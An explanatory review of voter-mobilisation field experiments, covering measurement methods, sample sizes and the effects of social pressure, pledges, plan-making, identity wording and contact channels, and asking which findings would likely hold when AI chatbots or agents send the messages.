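# Do field-experiment findings on mobilisation messages carry over to AI agents that ask people to act?

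## How turnout experiments work and what carrying over would require

Voter mobilisation is the effort by parties, candidates and civic groups to get people to vote. Organisers knock on doors, phone, post letters and send texts. *Improving instrumental variable estimators with post-stratification* (2023) describes the message as usually a simple reminder, which may include the election date and the address of the polling place. Organisers also use these methods to ask people to sign a petition, give to a charity or come to a meeting. A mobilisation message is any message meant to get someone to vote or do one of these other things.

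Since the late 1990s, political scientists have measured the effects of mobilisation messages with field experiments, which are randomised trials run in people's ordinary lives, usually without their knowledge. AI systems can now write such messages, send them and hold the conversation that follows. Whether the earlier findings apply to AI senders depends a good deal on what the trials measured, which is less obvious than a headline like "canvassing raises turnout by 8 points" suggests.

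### From the voter roll to the official record

Gerber and Green (2014), in *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization*, trace the problem of measuring a campaign's effect on turnout to the American election of 1924. Volunteers, including two million Boy Scouts, had urged citizens to vote, and turnout rose in some states. The political scientist Harold Gosnell wrote soon afterwards that nobody knew how much of the rise, if any, the campaign had caused.

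Decades later most researchers still relied on surveys. They asked people whether a party had contacted them and whether they had voted, then compared the two groups. In an influential 1993 book, Rosenstone and Hansen used this method to estimate that contact raised turnout by about ten percentage points. (A rise from 40% to 42% is 2 percentage points.) Gerber and Green distrust the estimate. Campaigns have records of who voted in past elections and tend to contact people who vote anyway, so the contacted group would have had higher turnout even without contact. People also misreport, and those who wrongly report a contact are more likely to say they voted when they didn't.

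A field experiment avoids both problems. Researchers start from the voter roll, the official list of registered voters, and randomly choose which people the campaign will try to contact and which it will leave alone. After the election, they check the official record to see who in each group voted. Because the groups were chosen at random, they would have voted at about the same rate without the campaign, so a gap too large to be chance is the campaign's effect. Gerber and Green revived the method with a 1998 trial in New Haven, Connecticut, and hundreds more have followed. These trials seldom cover a random sample of a whole country's voters, so researchers repeat them in many places.

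### Three measures of an effect

Suppose a civic group draws 20,000 names from the voter roll, assigns 10,000 to receive a phone call and leaves the other 10,000 uncalled as a control group. The callers reach 3,000 people. According to voting records, 4,240 people in the call group voted (42.4%), compared with 4,000 in the control group (40.0%).

The assignment effect, which researchers call the intent-to-treat effect, is the difference in turnout between everyone assigned to a call and everyone assigned to none, whether or not the call got through. Here it is 2.4 points. The contact rate, the share of the call group whom callers reached, is 30%. Dividing the assignment effect by the contact rate gives an effect of 8 points among those reached (2.4 / 0.30), or 240 extra votes from 3,000 conversations.

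The division assumes that a failed attempt to reach someone does not change what that person does. *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run such trials, calls this assumption the exclusion restriction. If it holds, the 7,000 people who never picked up add nothing to the gap, and all 240 votes came from the 3,000 who answered.

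Comparing the people reached with the people missed can overstate the effect of a call, because the two groups differ to begin with. Gerber and Green note that people whom callers struggle to reach are often much less likely to vote. Suppose that without a call, turnout would be 50% among those who answer and 35.7% among the others, which averages out to the control group's 40%. If the call raises turnout among those who answer to 58%, its effect on them is 8 points, but comparing them with the people missed gives a gap of 22 points.

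Dividing the effect of assignment by the share of people reached assumes that a call affects only the person who takes it, which can be false when voters live together. Foos and de Rooij phoned people in two-voter households in Birmingham, England, before a 2012 election for police commissioner. The callers reached about 45% of those they tried. Being assigned a call raised turnout by about 2 points, so the usual division gives an effect of about 4 points among those reached. *Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (2020) reanalyses the data to allow for effects between housemates. It estimates that the call raised turnout by about 7 points for someone who took it while their housemate got none, and by about 10 points for a housemate who never spoke to the caller.

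Defining who was "reached" is harder still when the sender is an AI. When a chatbot opens with a text, organisers can count the replies but cannot see who read the text without replying. If reading alone gets a few people to vote, organisers who divide the difference in turnout by the reply rate will credit those votes to the conversation. One remedy is a placebo. EGAP describes a trial in which some people got an automated call urging them to vote and others got one urging them to recycle, so that researchers could compare the people who picked up in each group. A chatbot that talks about recycling would serve the same purpose, provided that people are as likely to reply to it as to the one that talks about voting.

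The effect among those reached also describes those people and nobody else. Yao and Yin (2026), in *Bridging Local and Population Causal Effects*, write out the difference. Put in terms of phone calls, it is:

effect among those reached = average effect for everyone + Cov(effect, chance of being reached) / average chance of being reached

The covariance, Cov, is positive when the people who are easiest to reach are also the easiest to persuade to vote. The 8 points then overstate the call's effect on everyone else. This matters when comparing senders, because a volunteer and a chatbot could have the same effect on each person and still show different effects among those reached if different people answer them.

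Published figures mix the measures, which makes comparisons misleading. Mann and Haenschen, in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, re-analysed 240 American trials. In major elections, calls by paid callers raised turnout by 0.74 points among the people reached. Texts to strangers had an assignment effect of 0.22 points; an effect among those reached can't be calculated because nobody can observe who reads a text. Mann and Haenschen put the contact rate of professional phone centres at 36% in 1997 and 6% in 2018, but these numbers come from a report on telephone surveys and are only a rough guide to campaign calls. At a 6% contact rate, the assignment effect of calls would be about 0.04 points, well below the 0.22 for texts.

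### Why the trials are so large

An approximate formula gives the number of people a trial needs in each group to compare two rates:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the size of each group, p is the average turnout across the two groups, and d is the difference in turnout the researchers want to detect, with p and d written as fractions. The 1.96 reflects a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none, and the 0.84 reflects an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The term p(1 − p) measures how much turnout varies between people, and it is largest when half of them vote. The formula simplifies one that Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) set out for medical trials in *Statistical primer*.

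For the invented phone trial, p is 0.412 and d is 0.024, which gives about 6,600 people per group, so 10,000 is enough. The estimate is still imprecise, because the 95% range around the 2.4 points runs from about 1.0 to 3.8. Dividing by the contact rate widens the range, so the 8 points could be anywhere from 3.5 to 12.5.

Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the sample needed. To detect the 0.22 points that texts achieve in major elections, from a base of 40%, researchers would need about 780,000 people in each group. A low contact rate also increases the sample needed. David McKenzie calculates in the World Bank's *Power Calculations 101* that a programme that reaches a quarter of its targets needs 16 times the sample of one that reaches them all, and a programme that reaches a twentieth needs 400 times. If the callers in the example had reached everybody, they would have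 needed about 600 people per group. At a 6% contact rate, they would need about 164,000.

Researchers therefore prefer low-interest elections, where effects are bigger and easier to see. Mann and Haenschen found that the common tactics are 33% to 76% less effective in national elections than in low-interest ones, and only 40 of their 240 trials took place in presidential years. Any claim that a chatbot matches a human canvasser has to specify the kind of election. Null results also need careful interpretation, because a trial with 2,000 people per group and 40% turnout can reliably detect only assignment effects above about 4.3 percentage points. No tactic that Mann and Haenschen pooled averages that much at realistic contact rates, so a chatbot could equal the best of them and still appear to have no effect.

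### Mobilising is different from persuading

Turnout campaigns mostly try to get people who already agree to act, while persuasion tries to change the minds of people who disagree or have no view. Success at one is poor evidence of success at the other. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) pooled 40 field experiments on whether campaign contact changes which candidate Americans choose in general elections, then added nine new ones. The average effect was zero in both sets. Contact had an effect in only two rare circumstances. The first was when a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested unusually heavily in finding persuadable voters. The second was when the campaign contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, though that effect later faded.

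The split between changing opinions and prompting action also appears with AI. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots talk to 14,779 British adults about causes with real petitions. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Across versions of the chatbot, effects on opinions and on signing were only weakly correlated (0.05 across 15 versions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight in the other), though these are too few versions to rule out a moderate link. Still, most research on AI persuasion measures only opinions, and it would be rash to use it to predict turnout or donations.

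### Kinds of AI involvement

"AI outreach" covers at least three arrangements. In one, an AI drafts the message and a person sends it. The recipient still deals with a person, who can answer questions and may be a neighbour. Only the wording is different, so older findings about senders should mostly still hold.

When an AI converses with a recipient who hasn't been told it is a machine, any effect that depends on believing the sender is human lasts as long as that belief does. Disclosure removes the belief. Comparing an undisclosed AI with a human sender therefore tests how well the AI handles the conversation, while comparing it with a disclosed AI tests the effect of knowing that the sender is an AI. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) made the second comparison in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, in which the same chatbot introduced itself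 to some people as a human and to others as an AI. The difference in introduction had no measurable effect, but the study measured opinions about college tuition for immigrants and didn't ask anyone to act.

When the request comes from an AI agent, a system that takes steps towards a goal by itself, such as choosing whom to write to, it may also be unclear whose request it is. If the agent acts for a campaign, a known organisation is responsible for the message. But if someone has given it a goal to pursue alone, recipients have no obvious person to ask who is behind the request.

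### Where a finding can fail to carry over

Campbell and Stanley (1963), quoted in *External Validity* (2015), define external validity as the question of which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect generalises to. Egami and Hartman (2023) use much the same four headings. According to *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024), they also separate generalising the size of an effect from generalising only its sign. A message that works when volunteers send it may well have a positive effect when a chatbot sends it, even if the effect size measured with volunteers is useless as a forecast. A finding could fail to carry over to an AI sender under any of the four headings.

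An AI may reach a smaller share of the people it tries to contact. People have to receive a message before they can accept it, and Chen and colleagues point out that almost all research on AI and political persuasion skips this step by showing the message to people who have agreed to look. Ben Tappin's essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the general case. Low cost may let an AI sender try many more people, which helps raise the total number of votes but not the contact rate.

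Fewer people may reply to a chatbot when they aren't paid to. If the opening text has no effect of its own, the assignment effect of a chatbot is the share of people it reaches, times the share of those who reply, times the effect of the conversation. In the later of two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation raised petition signing by 19.7 points, a huge effect by the standards of this field, but the researchers paid participants about £12 an hour. If one in twenty people would hold the same conversation unpaid, and it worked equally well on them, the assignment effect would be about 1 point. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that getting people to engage is the main bottleneck.

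Some messages work because the recipient expects another person to know, and perhaps to mind, whether they voted. The best-known example is the Michigan mailing experiment, in which mailings threatened to tell the neighbours. This mechanism may need a human, since it is far from clear that people mind what a chatbot thinks of them.

Finally, the requested action may differ from voting. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments who signed a petition did so right after the conversation, by typing a name and an email address into a pop-up window. A voter has to remember the request for days and then go to a polling place or mail a ballot. Official voting records also cover everyone, including people who ignored the message, whereas a charity or petition site usually has records only of the people who acted.

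## Which messages raised turnout when people sent them

Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, note that in trials before 2006 turnout depended on how an appeal reached people and hardly at all on its wording. They suggest that the messages were too similar, or that people paid them too little attention. Their own trial in Michigan showed that some messages work far better than others. Unlike a reminder of the election date, which only has to be read, a threat to tell the neighbours works only if the sender can carry it out.

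### Social pressure

Whether an American voted is public information, although the choice of candidate is secret. Gerber and colleagues used this information in an experiment before Michigan's August 2006 primary, which had few important contests. From a list of 180,002 households, they sent nothing to 99,999 and one of four mailings to each of the rest, with about 20,000 households per version. Every version included the line "DO YOUR CIVIC DUTY—VOTE!"

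| Mailing | What it contained besides the appeal to duty | Turnout | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | | 29.7% | |
| Civic Duty | Nothing more | 31.5% | 1.8 |
| Hawthorne | Notice that researchers would check whether the recipient voted, with a promise to tell nobody | 32.2% | 2.5 |
| Self | The household's own voting record, with a promise to mail an updated chart after the election | 34.5% | 4.9 |
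| Neighbors | The same, plus the neighbours' records | 37.8% | 8.1 |

Only 17.7% of Michigan's registered voters voted in that primary. Turnout in the control group was much higher because the researchers had excluded everyone who skipped the 2004 presidential election. They also excluded households likely to vote by post or to prefer the Democratic primary, which had almost no contests. The results therefore describe people who vote at least sometimes.

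The Neighbors mailing raised turnout by 8.1 points, about as much as a visit from a canvasser. The comparison favours canvassing, because the 8.1 points is an average over everyone assigned the mailing, while the canvassing figures cover only people who opened the door. Each extra vote from the mailing cost $1.93, against roughly $20 for a typical door-to-door campaign.

Gerber and colleagues explain the result by extending a standard model of voting. In their version, a person votes if

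pB + β₁D + απ + β₃πD > C

Here p is the chance of casting the deciding vote, B is what the person gains if the preferred side wins, and C is the cost of voting. D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and π is the voter's estimate of the chance that others will find out whether he or she voted. β₁ and α are the weights the voter puts on these last two. Because p is close to zero in any large election, the other terms have to outweigh C for the person to vote.

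The last term, β₃, allows for exposure to change how much duty matters. A negative β₃ would mean that exposure reduces the satisfaction of voting for its own sake, much as rewards can reduce students' interest in their schoolwork. The estimate of β₃ from the Michigan data is about zero. After allowing for how likely people were to vote anyway, the mailings worked about equally well on frequent and occasional voters. The test is rough because it uses past voting to measure a person's sense of duty, but it gives no sign that pressure makes duty matter less.

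The differences between the mailings' effects are more useful for thinking about AI than the headline figure. Telling people that researchers were watching but would keep the results private added 0.7 percentage points to the effect of the appeal to duty. Showing the voting record to the household added another 2.4, and showing it to the neighbours added 3.2 more. These comparisons don't perfectly isolate exposure, since the Self mailing also introduced the updated chart. Still, 5.6 of the 8.1 points came from exposure to people the recipient lived with or near, and very little came from the sender's own knowledge. To apply social pressure, a sender therefore needs access to the record and a believable intention to pass it on.

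Later trials produced smaller effects than the Michigan one. Mann and Haenschen found that social pressure mail raised turnout by an average of 2.45 points in low-interest elections (15 trials) and 1.38 points in national ones (5 trials, only one of them in a presidential year). Other mail raised it by 0.46 and 0.28 points respectively, about a fifth as much. The Michigan effect is more than three times the average for social pressure mail. Part of that gap may be due to milder mailings, since Mann and Haenschen's averages include social pressure messages of any strength.

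### The backlash and softer approaches

Many recipients of the Neighbors mailing rang the number printed on it and demanded to be taken off the list. J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary by a research centre that promotes randomised trials, treats the calls as a sign that enforcing a norm can have drawbacks. Psychologists use the term reactance for the urge to defy a heavy-handed demand. Gerber and colleagues cite a study in which signs telling people not to litter led to more littering than no sign at all. In Michigan, turnout rose by 8.1 points overall, so any defiance was much weaker than the pressure. But people angered by a mailing in August may be less willing to donate or volunteer in October, and a trial that only checks voting records will miss that. Mann and Haenschen list backlash against the sender among the concerns that need further research.

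The Self mailing is already a milder version, since it leaves out the neighbours, and it still raised turnout by 4.9 points. Philadelphia's city government tried another in 2019. According to *Results from a 2020 field experiment encouraging voting by mail*, the city sent some registered voters a series of postcards over several months, with feedback on their own voting history. The idea was that people who expect to hear from the sender again will be more inclined to vote. The postcards replace the threat of exposure with a continuing relationship, in which the sender will notice if the recipient doesn't vote.

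In trials published in 2011, the political scientist Costas Panagopoulos also used people's voting records, but thanked them for having voted before. In *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior*, Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) count gratitude among the messages that have raised turnout, and describe it as a subtler way to reinforce good civic behaviour. Green, McGrath and Aronow concluded in a review, quoted in *Walking the walk?* (Costa, Schaffner and Prevost, 2018), that arguments for voting, such as civic duty or a close race, have fairly minor effects, while norms such as social pressure and gratitude have much stronger ones.

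It is less clear why thanking people raises turnout. People may like being appreciated and want to earn it again. But someone who is thanked for voting last time also learns that the sender has looked up their record. The Hawthorne mailing told people the same thing in a colder tone. The sender needs some standing to speak for the community that benefits if appreciation is the cause, but needs only the voting record if the cause is being observed.

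### Pledges

A pledge relies on people's wish to keep their word rather than on other people's opinions. Costa and colleagues tested pledges in 2016 with Defend Our Future, an Environmental Defense Fund campaign that was recruiting students on college campuses. They randomised which request organisers made during each shift of about four hours. In some shifts, organisers asked everyone they met to sign a pledge to vote, and in others, to sign a card requesting a reminder about the election. Before election day, pledgers received their own pledge in the post, and the rest received a generic reminder. Both groups had met an organiser and got a reminder, so the difference in their turnout is what the pledge adds to ordinary contact.

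In the first trial, before the Pennsylvania primary, organisers met most students after the registration deadline. Among everyone they signed up, turnout was 15.1% for pledgers and 15.7% for the others. Among those who could still have voted, it was 39.1% for pledgers and 34.6% for the others, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.20). The second trial avoided this problem because it took place in Colorado, which allows registration up to election day. In the general election there, 65.0% of 4,374 pledgers voted, compared with 60.8% of 1,841 others (p = 0.007).

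Combining the trials, Costa and colleagues estimate that pledging raised turnout by 3.7 percentage points, with a 95% range from 1.0 to 6.4. Among people who had never voted before, it raised turnout by 5.6 points. That is a large gain from changing the words on a card, but it calls for caution because adjusting for which organiser recruited each student lowers the Pennsylvania estimate from 4.5 to 2.4 points, though it barely changes Colorado's.

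The other problem is that the data include only people who signed. A less committed student might accept a reminder but refuse to make a promise, which would leave the pledge group more committed from the start. Costa and colleagues answer that pledge shifts made up 69.9% of the shifts in Pennsylvania and produced 71.3% of the signatures, and that the match was similarly close in Colorado. If many people had refused to pledge, the pledge shifts' share of signatures should have been lower. This is reassuring, but Pennsylvania had 93 shifts of varying size, so the check could miss a modest difference.

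Costa and colleagues offer two explanations. One is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions contradict what they have said. The other is self-perception, in which people infer what they care about from what they have done. Someone who remembers signing a pledge, for example, concludes that voting matters to them. Both should matter most for people without settled voting habits, and the effect was concentrated among first-time voters. Among Colorado students who had voted before, it was 0.6 percentage points and indistinguishable from zero.

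Costa and colleagues add that a commitment has a public side, because others may disapprove if someone breaks it. Their trials can't separate this from the private explanations, since an organiser was present each time. If private consistency explains the whole effect, the sender of a pledge only has to keep the card and post it back. Otherwise, the sender has to be someone whose disappointment would matter to the person who pledged.

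### Plan-making

A plan-making prompt gets people to say when, where and how they will act. Psychologists call the resulting plan an implementation intention. It links the action to a future situation, so that finishing work on Tuesday, for example, reminds someone to vote.

In *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, Nickerson and Rogers (2010) tested three phone scripts before Pennsylvania's 2008 Democratic presidential primary, in an experiment with 287,228 registered Democrats who had seldom voted in primaries. A commercial phone bank made the calls from the Saturday to the Monday before the election. The first script reminded people about the election and their duty to vote. The second added a question about whether they intended to vote. The third included all of this and added three planning questions about when they would go to vote, where they would be coming from, and what they would be doing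 just beforehand.

Turnout in the control group was 42.9%. The plain reminder had no detectable effect. Asking about intentions raised turnout by 0.5 points, a borderline result. The full script raised it by 0.9 points across everyone on its list. Callers reached only 23% of those people, so the effect among those reached was 4.1 points. In Mann and Haenschen's pooled trials, paid calls in low-interest elections raised turnout by an average of 1.66 points among those reached, so the script's three short questions seem to have more than doubled the usual effect.

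Nearly all of that effect came from people who were the only eligible voter in their household. The effect on those reached in these households was 9.1 points. In households with two or three eligible voters, it was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. Nickerson and Rogers think that people who live with other voters have already talked about when to vote. They found some support for this: people living without another voter were more likely to answer "don't know" to each planning question. The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, and people in the two kinds of household also differ in age, sex and race.

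It is also unclear whether the planning questions caused the increase in turnout. The full script, which also asked about intentions, raised turnout by 0.4 points more than the script that asked only about intentions. Chance alone could shift that difference by a point either way. Nickerson and Rogers acknowledge that their results aren't precise enough to separate the effects of the two kinds of question.

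Asking people whether they intend to vote has not reliably raised turnout. Greenwald and colleagues reported in 1987 that the question alone had raised turnout by 23 percentage points in the 1984 election, but Smith, Gerber and Orlich found no effect in a study with almost ten times as many people. In *Nudging Turnout* (2008), Goldstein, Imai and colleagues found that the question raised turnout in experiments around the 2005 German and 2006 American elections, but only when the voting date was close or people could choose when to vote.

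*Implementation Intentions, Information, and Voter Turnout*, a later experiment, describes the planning result as largely unreplicated. VoteAmerica's *2018 Ballotready "make a plan to vote" impact analysis* reports a trial in which an online planning tool attached to BallotReady, a voter guide, had no significant effect on turnout, though the estimates were mostly small and positive. VoteAmerica offers several possible reasons, including that BallotReady's users were likely to vote anyway and that few people may have used the tool. People can also skip a web page's questions more easily than a caller's.

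If the psychological account is right, plan-making can work even when the sender has no authority over the recipient and no relationship with them. The sender does have to hold the recipient's attention long enough to get answers to three questions.

### Identity wording

Identity wording would be the easiest of these techniques to use, if it worked. Bryan and colleagues reported in 2011 that people were more likely to vote after answering ten survey questions about being "a voter" than after answering the same questions about "voting". They argued that the noun presents voting as a chance to claim an identity that people value. Participants took the survey online the day before the election or early on election day. The effects were very large; in California in 2008, 95.5% of the noun group voted, compared with 81.8% of the verb group. If the groups were equal in size, that is 42 of 44 people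 compared with 36 of 44.

Gerber and colleagues repeated the experiment by phone before the 2014 primaries in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee. Two more replications followed, and Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020), in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, set all five trials side by side:

| Election | People compared | Turnout with "vote" | Difference with "voter" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
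| California, president, 2008 | 88 | 82% | +14 |
| New Jersey, governor, 2009 | 214 | 79% | +11 |
| Three states, primaries, 2014 | 4,468 | 31% | −1 |
| Three states and Houston, governors and mayor, 2015 | 3,078 | 44% | −2 |
| Seven states, president, 2016 | 1,678 | 79% | −3 |

None of the three negative differences is statistically significant. The small size of the early trials helps explain the pattern. In a trial of 214 people with turnout around 85%, a difference has to be nearly 10 percentage points to be significant.

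Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) defend the original result in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*. They argue that the 2014 trial was never a fair test. They say being a voter is an attractive identity when everyone is talking about a big election, but nearly half of the primaries in that trial were uncontested, and fewer than one in ten was competitive enough to attract much public attention. The 2015 trial covered more prominent elections, but it ran for four days, so some people answered the questions well before they could vote. Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the 2015 data and concluded that the effect was there. They also argue that researchers who repeat a famous study get more attention if the replication fails, and that they have enough freedom in design and analysis to make it fail, even when they register their plans in advance.

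The 2016 trial deals with most of this. Gerber and colleagues surveyed people online the day before a presidential election, in states that included three of the most closely contested. Turnout was 2.6 points lower with the noun wording than with the verb wording, with a 95% range of roughly −6.5 to 1.3. This is a simple difference between two percentages, so it leaves little room for the analytic discretion that Bryan and colleagues object to. The researchers counted the 18.6% of people they couldn't find in the voter files as non-voters. That would shrink a real effect by about a fifth, which is far too little to hide the original 11-point effect. In the three competitive states, turnout was 0.8 points higher with the noun wording, a difference well within chance. A small effect in exactly the right conditions is still possible, but the original one almost certainly doesn't exist.

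Since the technique works entirely through the recipient's self-image, it would ask nothing of a sender beyond being noticed.

### Plain information

In the 2014 trial, a short standard message raised turnout more than either version of the survey. Callers gave the date of the primary, said that many citizens were expected to turn out, and asked whether the person knew about the election. Compared with a call about grocery shopping, the message raised turnout by 2.1 points among the people reached. The noun and verb surveys raised it by 0.9 and 1.3 points, and neither result was significant. The short message wasn't purely informational, though, because the line about other citizens appeals to a norm.

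Plain information otherwise has small and inconsistent effects. The standard reminder in Nickerson and Rogers's trial had no effect on turnout. Two earlier experiments had found that assuring people their ballot is secret raises turnout among recently registered people who haven't voted, but Gerber, Huber and colleagues found no effect when they sent similar mailings in Mississippi in 2014 (*The effect on turnout of campaign mobilization messages addressing ballot secrecy concerns*, 2017).

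The organisation Vote Forward sent voters handwritten letters before a 2023 judicial election in Wisconsin. The letters named the candidates and gave a link to a nonpartisan guide. Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* reports that they raised turnout by 0.6 points among voters of colour, from a baseline of 33%. Among Democratic-leaning voters, almost all of them white, baseline turnout was 69% and the effect was 0.1 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Vote Forward thinks the campaigns, which had spent more than $50 million on the race, had already mobilised this second group. That fits the usual pattern, but the second group's letters also quoted the candidates' opinions, so the groups differed in more than baseline turnout.

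When information raises turnout, it does so by telling people something they didn't know or had forgotten, so it helps least when an election gets heavy news coverage. In Mann and Haenschen's data, direct mail in presidential years raised turnout by an average of 0.05 points, with a range from −0.24 to 0.33. An exception is a get-out-the-vote message that Facebook showed its users. It increased voting in 2010, and Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, found another significant increase when they repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. To send a reminder, the sender only needs to be noticed and to be credible about dates and places.

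All of these averages may be out of date, because Mann and Haenschen used trials that Green and Gerber had collected by 2019, many of them run before contact rates fell. Green and Gerber's collection is also incomplete in ways that are hard to correct for. Trials that find no effect often go unpublished, which would make the averages too high, but campaigns also keep their most successful tactics secret from rivals, which would make the averages too low.

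### Predictions for an AI sender

What follows are predictions from the mechanisms above, not findings about AI.

Social pressure should carry over if the AI delivers the message for an organisation that can tell others whether people voted. Most of the Michigan effect came from the neighbours and the household, who are still human when an AI writes the letter. An AI that shows people an accurate voting record and names the organisation that will send out the updated chart should keep most of the effect. An AI that only tells people it will check whether they voted is closer to the Hawthorne mailing, which added 0.7 points, and it may add less because the researchers in that study were human. Complaints should carry over too, and may well increase if people resent being watched by a machine more than by a political scientist.

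The effect of thank-you messages from an AI is the hardest to predict. If thanks work because people value the appreciation, a sender identified as an AI should do worse than a person. If they work because recipients learn that somebody has seen their voting record, the sender should make little difference. An experiment could test these explanations by having an AI and a person each send two versions, one that mentions the recipient's voting record and one that thanks people in general terms.

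Pledges will probably lose some of their effect when an AI asks for them. An AI can store a promise and send it back a week before the election as easily as an organiser can, and people want to be consistent with themselves even when nobody else knows about the promise. But any part of the 3.7 points that came from promising a person face to face should shrink or disappear.

Plan-making should work almost as well with a chatbot among people who answer, because the effect comes from the questions and a chatbot can ask them. It should help most where people have nobody at home to plan with. But few people may reply. If one in twenty does, the 4.1-point effect of the Pennsylvania calls would fall to about 0.2 points averaged over everyone messaged, roughly the effect of an ordinary text to a stranger in a national election.

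Plain information should also carry over to AI agents, with the same small effects, as long as people believe it. Recorded phone calls offer some support because they involve no live caller, and they raised turnout by 0.58 percentage points in the five trials in low-interest elections that Mann and Haenschen pooled.

Identity wording such as "be a voter" had no measurable effect in the larger trials with human callers and online surveys, so it should have no effect when an AI uses it. We would learn nothing about chatbots from a trial in which one used this wording and turnout didn't change.

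## How much the sender and the channel mattered before AI

Campaigns also choose who delivers a message and through which channel. Researchers have two main explanations for why that choice affects turnout, and they lead to opposite expectations for an AI sender.

According to the first view, personal contact gets people to vote, because voting is a social occasion and people see more point in it when another person has talked to them about it. Visits and live phone calls should therefore raise turnout, while letters, emails and recorded messages should do little. Malhotra, Michelson and colleagues (2011) note in *Text Messages as Mobilization Tools* that most field experiments up to then had stressed this kind of social connection.

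Allison Dale and Aaron Strauss proposed the alternative, called noticeable reminder theory, in 2009. They argue that people weigh the costs and benefits of voting when they register, so anyone on the voter roll has already shown an interest. Some registered voters then lose track of the date, and a reminder just before the election will get them to the polls if they notice it, whether or not a person delivers it. On this view, letters and emails fail because people overlook them.

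Both explanations could be partly true. A doorstep conversation is both personal and hard to overlook, so its success supports either one. Better tests come from messages that people notice but that involve no personal contact, which is also a fair description of a text from an AI.

### Doors, phones and letters

During the 1998 election in New Haven, Gerber and Green randomly assigned nonpartisan visits, phone calls and letters among about 30,000 registered voters. *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout* (Gerber and Green, 2000) reports that visits raised turnout substantially, letters slightly and calls not at all. The political scientist Kosuke Imai disputed the finding about calls, and Gerber and Green published a correction and a reply in 2005. Later trials also found that scripted commercial calls have little effect. *Get-Out-the-Vote Phone Calls*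 (Ha and Karlan, 2008) pooled nine studies of such calls and found that they raised turnout by an average of 0.5 percentage points among the people reached.

That order fits the personal-contact account if contact with a paid stranger reading a script is barely personal. It fits noticeable reminder theory less well, because an answered phone call is a noticeable reminder.

The results are more complicated in larger collections of trials. The table below uses Mann and Haenschen's pooled American estimates. For visits and live calls, the last two columns show the effect among people reached, multiplied by a realistic contact rate: 25–30% for visits, 10–12% for volunteer calls and 6% for paid calls.

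| Contact | Effect among those reached, low-interest elections | Same, national elections | Assignment effect, low-interest elections | Same, national elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | 4.58 | 3.05 | 1.1–1.4 | 0.8–0.9 |
| Volunteer call | 3.62 | 2.28 | about 0.4 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Paid call | 1.66 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Recorded call | | | 0.58 | too few trials |
| Text to a stranger | | | 0.58 | 0.22 |
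| Text to someone who agreed to hear from the sender | | | too few trials | 0.68 |
| Letter without social pressure | | | 0.46 | 0.28 |

Visits and volunteer calls have the largest effects on the people they reach, as the personal-contact account predicts. But few people now answer the phone, so a text to a stranger produces at least as many votes per person targeted as a volunteer's call in low-interest elections, and about as many in national ones. Mann and Haenschen advise campaigns to visit people who can be found at home and text the rest. Letters that use social pressure produce more votes per person targeted than visits or texts, although nobody speaks to the recipient. Canvassers would have to reach more than 45% of their targets in national elections, and more than 53% in low-interest ones, to match the letters.

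The table also shows that texts and letters do about equally well on average. This is a problem for noticeable reminder theory. If letters fail because people overlook them, texts should do clearly better.

European results don't fit either explanation well. *Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe?* combined the existing European studies with two new Danish trials. The pooled effect of a visit was much smaller than in the United States, and the Danish trials found no effect. Yet voters in Denmark, like those in Connecticut, were visited by a person who was hard to miss. The study found no strong relationship between turnout and the size of the effect on either continent, so Europe's high turnout doesn't clearly explain the difference.

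In an American trial among evangelical Christians, *Mobilizing Peripheral Partisan Voters* found that visits alone had minimal effects compared with text messages, though visits could help when campaigns combined them with some other forms of contact. Reminders close to the election seemed to be critical.

### What makes a phone call work

In the early trials, calls from volunteers raised turnout and calls from paid staff didn't. *Volunteer Phone Calls Can Increase Turnout* (Nickerson, 2006) draws on eight volunteer experiments to argue that even a brief nonpartisan call works if it is personal enough. One possible reason for the difference is that volunteers care about the election and the people they call can tell. Another is that paid callers made worse calls.

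Nickerson (2007), in *Quality Is Job One*, tested the second possibility in an experiment with more than 100,000 people during the 2002 congressional elections. Professional and volunteer phone banks called during the same period, and the earlier pattern reversed: well-run professional calls raised turnout, while volunteer calls did little. Ha and Karlan put the professional effect at about 5 percentage points among those reached. The successful professionals used interactive scripts and spoke at an easy pace with short pauses. The effect faded substantially with time, and the specific message seemed to matter less than tone and timing.

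One would expect the effect of a reminder to fade. The rest of the result suggests that "personal" describes how a caller talks, since a paid stranger can do as well as a committed volunteer. That is encouraging for AI, which can imitate a way of talking more easily than it can acquire a stake in the election.

The comparison has a weakness, though, because the phone banks used different scripts as well as different staff, and the scripts also varied between places. Ha and Karlan therefore hired one commercial phone bank and varied only the script. Their experiment covered 274,443 registered voters in North Carolina and Missouri in the week before the 2004 presidential election.

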